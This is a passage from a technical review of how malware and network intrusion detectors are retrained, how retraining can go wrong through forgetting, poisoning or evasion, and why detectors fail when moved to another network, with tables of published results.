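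Neither study compared its monitors with a less frequent fixed schedule. Retraining at every second batch would halve the number of trainings without any monitor, and retraining at every third would cut it by two-thirds. The results therefore don't show whether the monitors triggered retraining at good times or whether retraining at every batch was unnecessary.

### The same number of updates, at different times

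*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) made the comparison fairer by giving each policy the same budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. It tested a fixed schedule against two triggers on artificial data, loan records and LUFlow, a collection of network traffic labelled as benign or malicious. One trigger started retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a common drift detector that compares older and newer errors and signals a change when they differ by more than chance would explain.

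After sudden or gradual drift, the fixed schedule beat the triggers by 8.6 to 16.0 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data and by up to 27 points on LUFlow. The triggers did better only when the data alternated between two states. The error threshold wasted most of its budget on random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN missed gradual drift and left much of its budget unused.

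False alarms could be an even greater problem in security, where attacks are rare. Dasari also tried a dataset of card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial settings, the error rate fluctuated so much that ADWIN used its entire budget before the drift.

A retraining schedule can also fail if an update takes longer than the interval between updates. In one setting, the schedule called for retraining every 500 inputs, but 520 inputs arrived in the time it took to train and install a model. Each update was still in progress when the next came due, so the system skipped every second one. A monthly schedule would fail in the same way if labelling, hardening and testing took five weeks.

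In 54 comparisons, no retraining policy had a practically significant advantage over never retraining when Dasari's model also made a small adjustment after every input. But this was a simple linear model that received the correct label immediately after each prediction. Reliable malware labels arrive much later, so this result offers little help to most security teams. The triggers that relied on errors also used immediate labels, so they would probably react later in practice.

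These results don't rule out good triggers. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a policy that learns from experience when retraining is useful. With delayed labels, the policy outperformed a fixed schedule that retrained equally often. A trigger's gains can be attributed to its timing only if it outperforms such a schedule.

### CARA puts a price on an old model

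Drift monitors ignore the price of an update. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, therefore developed CARA, which compares that price with the cost of keeping an old model. They estimate the second cost from the model's mistakes on new labelled data, giving more weight to mistakes on inputs similar to those that users currently submit:

$$\psi(q,D,M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\text{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y)$$

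Here q is a user's input, D is a set of labelled examples, M is the model, and ℓ is 1 if M misclassifies example x and 0 otherwise. The similarity sim(q, x) is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If a malware detector starts making mistakes on mobile games but a company's staff submit only office software, the cost of keeping the old detector is low. CARA calculates this cost on the new data, summed over all the users' inputs, and subtracts the same sum for the old training data to get the increase since training.

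The operator expresses the cost of an update in the same unit as the cost of keeping the current model, for instance as equivalent to 150 misclassified inputs. CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the current cost of keeping the model passes a threshold, the second when the cost accumulated since the last update does, and the third on a fixed schedule. Each version tries different settings on past data and keeps the setting with the lowest total cost.

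The accumulated version closely resembles the ten-week rule. When losses grow steadily, the best time to retrain is when the losses since the last update equal the cost of an update. In the example, they reach that cost, 20,000 dollars, in week ten. CARA chooses its threshold from past data, so it can also suit other patterns of loss.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with ADWIN on three real datasets. The table shows results for the version of CARA with a threshold on the current cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs. The last two columns show how much the total cost exceeded that of the best schedule, calculated in hindsight.

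| Data | Retrainings, CARA | Retrainings, ADWIN | Accuracy, CARA | Accuracy, ADWIN | Excess cost, CARA | Excess cost, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4 | 20.0 | 68% | 72% | 8% | 286% |
| Flight delays | 27.7 | 24.0 | 60% | 62% | 6% | 86% |
| Forest types | 16.6 | 43.2 | 66% | 80% | 26% | 74% |

CARA had much lower costs, but the results don't support the abstract's claim of better accuracy. Its average accuracy was lower than ADWIN's on all three datasets and no higher than that of DDM, another drift detector, on any of them. On the electricity data, even never retraining cost only 17% more than the best possible strategy, so frequent retraining wasn't worthwhile at most of the retraining costs tested.

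The cost comparison also favours CARA because it uses CARA's own estimate of the cost of keeping an old model, rather than the mistakes users experienced. On the forest data, an accuracy gap of 14 percentage points might matter more to a user than the estimate implies.

### Forecasting whether an update will pay

CARA judges an old model by its recent mistakes and doesn't adjust its settings once in use. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast how the current model and its possible replacements will perform. They choose a retraining schedule θ to minimise

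$$C_\alpha(\theta) = eN\left(\alpha\,|\theta| + \sum_{t=1}^{H} pe_{r(t),t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

The schedule covers H periods and includes |θ| retrainings. The model used in period t was trained in period r(t) and has an expected error rate of pe. Each period has N predictions, each error costs e, and each retraining costs c.

The ratio α is the cost of an update divided by the loss if every prediction in a period were wrong. Suppose an update costs 20,000 dollars, the detector checks 10,000 files a month and each error costs 10 dollars on average. Then α is 0.2, and the update pays for itself if the monthly reductions in error rate add up to more than 0.2, for example more than five percentage points in each of four months.

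Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule, r*:

$$r^* \le H - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

L is the largest possible difference in error rate, in any one period, between two models trained one period apart. If H is 8, α is 0.2 and L is 0.02, the limit is 4.8, so the best schedule has at most four retrainings. If the limit is below one, the best schedule has none. On one artificial dataset, the formula ruled out retraining only once α exceeded 0.96, although in hindsight retraining had stopped being worthwhile at about 0.5.

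In practice, L is estimated from past data, and a new attack can make the estimate far too low. If a fresh model could reduce errors by 50 percentage points, the formula would allow seven retrainings in eight periods, which gives almost no guidance. The formula is also slightly too strict when updates have a very low cost. With a single period to plan for, an update that costs 0.01 and reduces the error rate by 0.5 is clearly worthwhile, yet the formula gives a limit below one retraining. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out high-cost updates than for planning low-cost ones.

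The limit doesn't tell a team when to retrain. For that, Regol and colleagues use a forecasting method called UPF:

1. It collects the error rates of models from earlier periods, each tested on later data. The main experiments started with seven earlier periods and 21 such measurements.
2. It fits a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and the recent change in average feature values.
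3. It uses the forecasts and their uncertainty to estimate the range of possible total costs if the team retrains now and if it keeps the current model.
4. It compares the 95th percentile of the two ranges, a cautious estimate of a bad outcome, and retrains if that figure is lower with an update.
5. After each period, it adds the new measurements and updates the regression.

Over eight periods, UPF had the lowest average cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the flight data. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of spam reviews. The electricity data show more clearly how the policies respond to α, the penalty for each retraining. Total cost here is the sum of the error rates and these penalties.

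| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, strict setting | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, current-cost threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because it doesn't take the cost into account. When the cost was high, CARA and UPF both did better than ADWIN by almost never retraining. When the cost was low, CARA still hardly retrained and did worse than ADWIN. UPF did better than both, but made fewer than half as many updates as the best schedule.

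UPF's weakest results were on a dataset of game reviews. When the cost of an update was low, UPF retrained about as often as the best schedule but at the wrong times, and policies that retrained more often had lower costs. On the same dataset, UPF's cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate of α, the cost of an update, was far off, so the estimate need not be exact.

Neither CARA's tests nor UPF's included malware or network traffic. UPF's forecasts depend on past patterns continuing, which is plausible for gradual drift but not for a disguise that no attacker has used before. A security team would also need a different measure of error, because Regol and colleagues count every mistake equally in their experiments. If 1% of files are malicious, a detector that misses all of them and raises no false alarms has an error rate of only 0.01. At an α of 0.2, a perfect replacement would take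 more than 20 months to recover the cost of retraining, even if the missed files included ransomware. The team would have to weight missed malware much more heavily than false alarms before it could use the forecast to decide when to retrain.

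## What can go wrong when a detector is retrained?

Retraining usually improves a detector on average, and any rule for when to retrain assumes that it will. But an update can also make the detector forget older threats, weaken its resistance to disguise, reinforce its own labelling mistakes, or teach it something an attacker planted in the training data.

### Forgetting older threats

A large antivirus company cannot retrain from scratch on every file it has collected. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) cites about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Continuing to train the existing model on only the new files takes less computation. This training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce errors on the new files, but the same adjustments can also change its answers on older ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

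A detector can safely forget malware that nobody uses any more. But a few families dominate Android malware for years, and their authors often reuse old samples or change them only slightly.

The usual safeguard against forgetting is replay, which mixes some stored old files into each update, but it doesn't always work. Ghiani and colleagues had a model learn to name 100 malware families, ten at a time. With one method that uses 1,000 stored files to limit forgetting, accuracy on earlier families still fell by 62 percentage points at the worst stage.

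### Better on average, worse on some files

Suppose an old detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and its replacement catches 920. The new version may have gained 20 files and lost none, or gained 80 and lost 60. The change in accuracy shows only the difference:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{share gained} - \text{share lost}$$

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a file that the old detector classified correctly but the retrained one gets wrong. Negative flips occur because training minimises average error, which can fall when the detector gets one more file wrong but corrects two others. Malware that the detector blocked before retraining can then run on a user's machine.

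Ghiani and colleagues measured these losses in two collections of Android apps, divided into three-month batches. After each update to a neural network, they tested it on malware from all the batches so far. "Newly missed" is the share of malware that the previous version caught and the new one didn't.

| Update method | Detection rate, 2017–2019 | Newly missed | Detection rate, 2014–2018 | Newly missed |
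|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| New apps and 200 stored apps | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
| New apps, with a consistency penalty | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| All apps so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

Retraining on all the data gave the best detection rate, but the detector still missed some malware it had caught before. Replaying 200 stored apps during retraining reduced these new misses only a little. In a separate test, increasing the number of stored apps towards 1,000 cut them by nearly half and hardly affected accuracy. The share of newly missed malware was higher for other models, reaching 6.4% for a linear model and 7.1% for a network that reads an app's instructions.

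The consistency penalty discourages the new model f from departing from the old one:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\sum_{i}\Big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\big(f_{\text{old}}\text{ is right on }x_i\big)\Big]\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

The last factor measures how far apart the two models' raw outputs are on file x_i, and λ weights the whole penalty. Every file has weight α, plus β if the old model classified it correctly. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so the penalty also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes, though less strongly.

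In the 2017–2019 apps, the penalty barely reduced detection. In the older collection, the detector with the penalty would miss 187 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 151, but would have about 12 fewer reversals per update. A defender whose priority is to catch malware should not use the penalty if it has that effect.

### Losing resistance between versions

A retrained detector can also lose resistance to evasion on individual inputs while its average resistance improves. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, first measured this with seven hardened image classifiers. They created new attacks on 2,000 images for each model, allowing small changes to every pixel. When they replaced a model with a more resistant one, the new model failed on roughly 2% to 6% of images that the old one had classified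 correctly under attack.

They then tried three ways of making each replacement. The table shows one of them, in which the new model was only slightly more resistant overall.

| Version | Errors, no attack | Errors under attack | Resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14.7% | 41.6% | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.9% | 40.7% | 6.3% |
| New model, with the consistency penalty | 6.8% | 66.1% | 26.1% |
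| New model, with hardening and a penalty | 11.3% | 40.5% | 6.0% |

The consistency penalty alone made the problem much worse. It requires further training, and in this version that training used only unaltered images, which undid much of the hardening. A team that tested only ordinary accuracy would have welcomed this update because it halved the errors. Ordinary updates similarly weakened McFadden and colleagues' hardened Android detectors.

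RCAT, in the last row, is Angioni and colleagues' own method, which trains on altered images and adds two penalties. One keeps the model being trained close to the new, more resistant model everywhere, and the other keeps it close to the old model on altered images that the old model got right. RCAT had a modest benefit, reducing the lost resistance in at least six of ten replacements but increasing it in at least three. Ghiani and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later applied the idea of flips to Android malware but did not test resistance to evasion.

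Another approach is to build the resistance into the model's structure, so that retraining can't remove it. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, describe MalSets, an Android detector whose malware score cannot fall when an attacker adds something to an app. It converts each feature into a row of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so an added feature can raise these values but never lower them. The final step never lowers the score when these values rise. None of five kinds of attack evaded MalSets in a 30-month test. Earlier detectors with this property lost accuracy, with one losing about 13% of its detection rate, but Herzog and colleagues report no such loss for MalSets.

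The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who removes or rewrites code may still succeed. A retrained version could also miss an app that the previous version caught, even if nobody has altered the app.

### Reinforcing its own mistakes

Self-poisoning occurs when a detector retrains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. It is hard to spot because test labels from the same source would contain the same mistakes, so the test files need labels from a different source.

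In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) built a defence program that learned which of four methods to use to update a network detector. Self-labelling earned the lowest average score, and the program used it less as training went on. But the score penalises using more data as well as losing accuracy, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong labels did.

### Learning from an attacker's data

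Defenders collect many of their training files from services where anyone can upload. In a poisoning attack, an attacker uploads files there so that the next update makes the detector worse. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that attackers can also corrupt labels copied from antivirus products, causing a detector to miss chosen malware or to flag chosen benign programs.

Replaying stored examples during retraining prolongs the damage if one of them is corrupted, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026).

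*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) reports that small changes to planted files substantially lowered a malware detector's detection rate. Filtering the incoming files with several similar models identified up to 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept most of the legitimate ones. Filtering therefore helps, but some poisoned files would still get through and some useful data would be lost.

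### Fooling the classifier but not the drift monitor

Many systems use a drift monitor to choose which new files an analyst should inspect. An attacker must then get the classifier to label the malware benign and keep the monitor from flagging it as unusual enough to inspect. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested whether attacks that fool the classifier also fool the monitor.

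The experiments used Windows files from BODMAS and a collection of Android apps. In each case, the analyst inspected the 500 most unusual of several thousand new files, which would take about six days at 80 files a day. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could raise feature values but not lower them. For Windows files, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features, because changing the others might break the program.

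Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. For Windows files, success rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest. Against both the classifier and a monitor called CADE, however, success could fall once the changes became too large.

CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from the centres of the benign and malware groups. A file far from both counts as drifted. Large changes pushed malware across the classifier's boundary, but they also produced combinations of values unlike anything in the training data. CADE placed these files far from the benign centre, so the analyst would see them.

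The other monitor, Transcendent, scores a file mainly by its distance from a decision boundary. A file deep on the benign side is rated typical even if it resembles no real benign program. Large changes designed to fool the classifier could therefore get past Transcendent, even though they failed against CADE. A monitor that relies on the same kind of boundary as the classifier gives less independent protection.

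Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning with benign files that carried a planted pattern. An analyst labelled every file correctly, but the classifier could still learn to associate the pattern with benign software and then pass malware that carried it. On Android, with the smallest changes, poisoning raised the attack's success rate from about 72% to 87%. On Windows it added little, because malware carrying the pattern already evaded most unpoisoned classifiers.

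With the monitors that used compressed features, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. The compression network has to reconstruct each file, so it must keep the poisoned files distinct. There was too little room for them near the benign centre, so the network moved them outward. In one Windows test, the average distance from that centre to malware with the pattern rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files grew from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network the distance hardly changed, so a defender can't rely on this effect.

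The experiment was extreme in that every file added in the update was poisoned. It also changed feature values without building working programs. Still, it shows that a defender should test the classifier and the monitor together, because an attack's success against one doesn't predict its success against both.

### Attackers who keep changing their traffic

An attacker could also try to outpace the updates. In Rivas and colleagues' simulation, an attack program altered network traffic and the defence program then updated the detector. On traffic from the staged dataset CICIDS2017, the attacks initially reduced accuracy from 96–98% to 64–69%. After the detector adapted, they reduced it from 92–96% to 76–78%. On traffic from home devices, adaptation made the detector worse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on attacks and on benign traffic, initially fell from 93–98% to 68–70%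 under attack. After adaptation, it fell from 80–86% to 66–68%.

Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used several simulated attackers, each trained to alter traffic differently from the others. The attackers took turns, and the defender retrained after each attack.

| Attacker | Accuracy before | After the attack | After the attack, ordinary traffic included | After retraining |
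|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 98.5% |
| Second | 96.2% | 34.8% | 60.4% | 92.2% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7.4% | 56.4% | 88.0% |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 4.3% | 44.7% | 92.4% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time but gave little protection against the next attacker. Rivas and Piplai attribute this to the variety of the attacks, but their second experiment makes that doubtful. When the first attacker had three turns in a row, accuracy after its attacks was 88.8%, then 31.5%, then 4.8%, almost the same decline as with three different attackers. An attacker that keeps learning from the current detector may be enough to cause this decline. The simulated attackers changed feature values directly, so some of the altered packets might not work on a real network.

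### Checking a new version before release

A fixed regression test is a stored set of files that every new version must classify correctly. It needs no new labels and little computing time, so it should delay a release by hours at most. But the set must be large enough to reveal losses. If an update misses 3% of the malware that the old version caught, a test with 100 of those malware files has about a 5% chance of showing no misses, while a test with 1,000 would show about 30.

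Requiring a new version to catch everything the old one caught would block nearly every update. The team could instead limit the number of lost detections and allow none for certain threats, such as ransomware. It can also write signatures for the files the new version misses, though these would not catch modified copies. To check resistance, the team must run a new attack against the new version, because files altered to fool the old one only test whether those same alterations still fail. This adds roughly as much time as another hardening attack. Ioannou and colleagues' system includes altered traffic among its release criteria.

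Testing on stored files doesn't measure how well the new version handles current threats, so the team can run both versions on the same recent data. An analyst only needs to label the files on which they disagree, because the rest can't affect which version is more accurate. If the versions disagree on 2% of 10,000 files, the analyst labels 200. Running both versions also delays the update. In the earlier example of a ten-week schedule, the old detector's losses had reached 4,000 dollars a week when the update was due, so a week's delay would cost about that much.

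Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, tested when such a comparison is worthwhile for network detectors. They labelled 32 recent flows, half of them attacks, and used them to compare the old and new models. One rule was to release the new model if it did at least as well as the old one, and a stricter rule was to release it only if it did better.

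The first experiment simulated false alarms from a drift monitor, with no real change in the traffic. The old model had been trained on 2,000 flows per class. The last three columns show the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping the old model.

| New model's training data and release rule | Labels per update | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
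| 512 per class, always release | 1,024 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| 512 per class, release unless worse | 1,056 | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 512 per class, release only if better | 1,056 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 per class, always release | 4,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The check mostly compensated for the new model's smaller training set. Training the new model on 2,000 flows per class, as many as the old model had, removed the average loss without any check, but it required 2,976 more labels per update, or 37 days of work at 80 labels a day. With equal training data, the checks had no clear average benefit, with or without drift.

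A check on 32 flows is also coarse, because with 16 flows in each class, one mistake changes balanced accuracy by about three points, more than any average loss in the table. The stricter rule did well largely because it released almost nothing, which is the right choice when the traffic hasn't changed.

That caution sacrifices accuracy when the old model is failing. In one replay of real traffic in time order, a model trained on Wednesday's data had a balanced accuracy of only 52% on Friday's. Releasing every update added 35 points, while the two simple checks added 28 and 29. A far more cautious rule that waited for statistical proof added less than one point. On a dataset where the old model still scored 83%, the simple checks did slightly better than releasing every update. Releasing every update did at least as well as never updating in all thirteen such replays.

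The old model's recent drop in accuracy is a better guide to how much an update will help than the drift alarm is. Across 250 alarms, larger drops were followed by larger gains from updating, with correlations of about −0.7 between the old model's change in accuracy and the gain. The monitor's own score had almost no correlation with the gain.

Some updates fail because of how the team builds them. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues at first made each new model use the old model's feature scaling, and on ToN-IoT the updates lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points under drift. When each new model calculated its own scaling, which needs no extra labels, updating raised balanced accuracy by 1.03 points.

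Finding attacks for the check can take longer than running it. If 1% of flows are attacks, an analyst would need to inspect about 1,600 random flows to find 16. Searching existing alerts instead cuts that number by a factor of five to eight, but can miss attacks that raise no alert. The experiments assumed that no attacker had tampered with the training data or the check.

Replay also slowed the model's adjustment to new traffic on UNSW-NB15 under drift. An update trained half on stored old data gained 2.0 points, compared with 4.1 points without the old data.

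### Going back to the old version

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend being able to roll back to an earlier version, though they did not test this. Storing an old version takes few resources, but the team has to keep its feature processing and alarm cut-off along with the model, since a mismatch could cause new errors. The team can switch back in minutes, but may take weeks to discover that it needs to if reliable labels arrive late.

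The restored detector will also miss whatever the update had taught it to catch. If the update failed because of poisoned data, the bad files will still be in the training set or the replay store after the model is restored, and the next update will learn from them again. The team therefore needs dated copies of the training data as well, and someone has to find the bad files before retraining can resume.

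## Why do detectors fail on another network, and what does it take to move them?

An organisation that has trained, hardened and tested a network detector may want to install it at a second site instead of repeating the work. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why this is difficult in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Even on a single network, bandwidth, connection length and the mix of applications vary immensely from hour to hour. Two sites can differ even more, since people at a university and people at a bank use different programs at different times of day. Organisations also set their own rules, so a file-sharing program may be acceptable at one site and forbidden at another.

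Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a flow record as the product of three things:

$$\text{flow record} = F(\text{communication},\ \text{network},\ \text{recording software})$$

Ideally, a detector would respond only to the attack, but its input also depends on the network and the software that recorded the traffic. One company's remote-login service may use port 22 and another's port 4022. Computers use port numbers to decide which program receives a packet. Recording products also measure duration in different units and calculate different features. The packets behind the public dataset UNSW-NB15 became 2.5 million flows in one format and 1.6 million in another. A detector trained on one version could fail on the other even though the traffic is the same.

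### Training on one network and testing on another

In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) used two datasets of staged traffic that contain many of the same attacks. CICIDS2017 comes from a laboratory network of 14 machines, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 500 machines on Amazon's cloud service. The researchers trained four kinds of model separately on each dataset and on a corrected version of each.

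The scores are correlations between a detector's answers and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The detectors averaged 0.95 on held-out flows from the same dataset, but only 0.29 on the other year's network. The published 0.29 counts one negative score as positive, and correcting the sign lowers the average to 0.27.

In 2026, Campos repeated the test on the uncorrected datasets and, unlike Cantone and colleagues, found that moving from 2017 to 2018 data was easier than the reverse. A random forest trained on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data, and one trained on the 2018 data had 0.459 on the 2017 data. Cantone and colleagues had found 0.258 and 0.512 for the same two tests.

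Part of the disagreement comes from the share of attacks in the test data. Campos discarded most of the benign traffic from 2018, so 58% of the flows in the test set were attacks. A detector that flagged every flow in that set would have an F1 of 0.73. Attacks made up 17% of the full 2018 dataset, which Cantone and colleagues used. At that share, Campos's random forest would have an F1 of about 0.62. The remaining gap must come from other choices, such as how each study prepared the data and set up the models.

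Detection and false positive rates don't depend on the mix of attacks and benign traffic, so they are a better guide than F1 to what an operator would experience. The random forest that Campos moved from 2017 to 2018 detected 68.3% of attacks, and the published scores imply a false positive rate of about 11%. On a network with a million events a day, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 68 attacks and raise about 109,000 false alarms. In the same test, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.381. It caught 23.5% of the attacks but wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of benign flows, or roughly 1,000 a day on the same network. No security team could work through the random forest's alarms, even though its F1 was twice as high.

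In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, and vice versa. A random forest's accuracy was 95.1% and 99.8% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Some of the drop is due to lost information, because the cross-dataset tests could use only the seven features the datasets share, while the tests within each dataset used all of its features.

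A simpler model, logistic regression, had an F1 of 0.875 when moved from UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT, but it got that score by flagging nearly every flow. About 78% of the test flows were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same.

### Anomaly detectors lose accuracy too

Anomaly detectors learn only from normal traffic, so they can't memorise the details of a staged attack. That might help them on a new network, but they depend even more than supervised models on what normal traffic looks like. In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) compared three anomaly detectors with four supervised models on four datasets that use the same flow format and the same 43 features. The table shows average F1.

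| Kind of model | Same dataset | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Anomaly detectors | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The anomaly detectors lost 28 points and the supervised models lost 56, so Layeghy and Portmann conclude that anomaly detectors generalise better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested the anomaly detectors on sets that were half attacks and the supervised models on the datasets' original mixes. On a set that is half attacks, flagging every flow gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.42 is a poor score.

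Verkerken and colleagues had earlier moved four anomaly detectors between the 2017 and 2018 datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random benign flow. Guessing gives 0.5. Cantone and colleagues report that the score fell by 30% on average and by 18% for the detector that transferred best.

This failure is easier for an operator to deal with than a supervised model's. The new site can train its own anomaly detector on a few weeks of unlabelled local traffic, provided no intruder is already on the network.

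### What the detectors had learned instead

These detectors often fail because they relied on shortcuts. Layeghy and Portmann found one in the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that starts at a number set by the sending computer and drops by one at every router. In a laboratory where a few machines launch all the attacks, the counter can identify those machines. One model trained on the BoT-IoT dataset used only this value when tested on ToN-IoT, treating high values as attacks and low values as benign.

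That model had an F1 of 0.855 on ToN-IoT and 0.049 on UNSW-NB15, which shows how a shortcut can appear to work on one network and fail on another. The share of attacks also matters, because 64% of the flows in ToN-IoT were attacks, compared with only 4% in UNSW-NB15. Layeghy and Portmann also report that transfer depends strongly on direction. Their main example is a model that scored 0.948 when moved from UNSW-NB15 to BoT-IoT. But that score is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise attacks, because 99.6% of BoT-IoT flows are attacks and flagging every flow would have scored 0.998.

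Campos suspects that detectors rely on a shortcut to catch cross-site scripting, an attack that hides hostile code in text sent to a website. Flow records contain none of that text, yet detectors caught a surprisingly large share of these attacks in the 2018 data. They may have recognised the packet timing or flow length of the tool that staged the attacks. If so, they would miss an intruder who used another tool.

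The staged attacks were also very repetitive. Cantone and colleagues found that one slow web attack accounted for 105,550 flows in their corrected 2018 data, but only 56 were distinct. In a flood attack from the same year, the average packet length was always 140.571429 bytes, while in 2017 it varied, evidently because the people staging the attack used different settings. A model that learns to recognize the attack by the 2018 length can therefore fail on another dataset, even if it performs perfectly on the 2018 data.

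Only one attack, Slowloris, looked similar in both years. It ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. For models trained on just the two most informative features, the score for Slowloris fell by 39% between networks, compared with 84% for the other attacks. This suggests that detectors can transfer when the attack leaves the same traces on both networks.

Wrong labels add to the problem. Liu and colleagues, cited by Cantone and colleagues, estimated that 6.7% of labels in the 2017 dataset and 7.5% in the 2018 dataset were wrong. For some attacks the share exceeded 75%. A model trained on one dataset learns that dataset's labeling errors, and its correct predictions on the other may be scored as wrong.

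### Flagging almost everything on an industrial network

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested detectors small enough to run on factory equipment. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network. They then tested these models without retraining on Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from a test bed for industrial control.

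The ranges below cover all four models. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy, detection rate and share of attacks.

| Test network | Attacks in the test data | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | about half | 95% | under 1% | 0.97 |
| Gotham | 10.6% | 46–61% | 34–57% | 0.18–0.28 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 67–98% | 98–99% | 0.09–0.13 |

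On WUSTL-IIoT-2021 the detectors flagged nearly all benign traffic. The three neural networks even flagged a larger share of benign flows than of attacks.

Port numbers often reveal which dataset a flow comes from. To keep the models from using this shortcut, Hakim and colleagues had replaced each port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1,024, from 1,024 to 49,151, and above 49,151. The models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

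The researchers consider this enough to explain the failure. It may explain many of the missed attacks on Gotham, but it doesn't fit WUSTL-IIoT-2021, where the detectors raised far too many alarms. Losing a sign of attack should make a detector raise too few. That dataset also lacks TCP flags, which mark events such as the start and end of a connection. The researchers filled in zeros for them, which may have caused some of the false alarms.

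Hakim and colleagues also report that WUSTL-IIoT-2021 looks like the easier network when the test data are balanced between attacks and benign traffic. But the published scores imply that the "balanced" test sets were about 10% attacks for Gotham and 37% for WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The apparent reversal therefore reflects the unequal mixes and is not evidence of which network is easier.

### Flawed datasets or different networks?

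If the public datasets are this poor, the cross-network failures might disappear with better data. One of Campos's tests helps to separate the causes by holding out whole attack campaigns within the same dataset, so the detector had to recognise a new campaign on a network it had trained on. On the 2017 data, this alone reduced the best F1 from 0.997 to 0.596.

The table compares that test with the move between networks, using random forests throughout.

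| Tested on | Trained on | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Other campaigns from 2017 | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| 2017 | 2018 network | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | Other campaigns from 2018 | 68.6% | 14.2% |
| 2018 | 2017 network | 68.3% | 10.9% |

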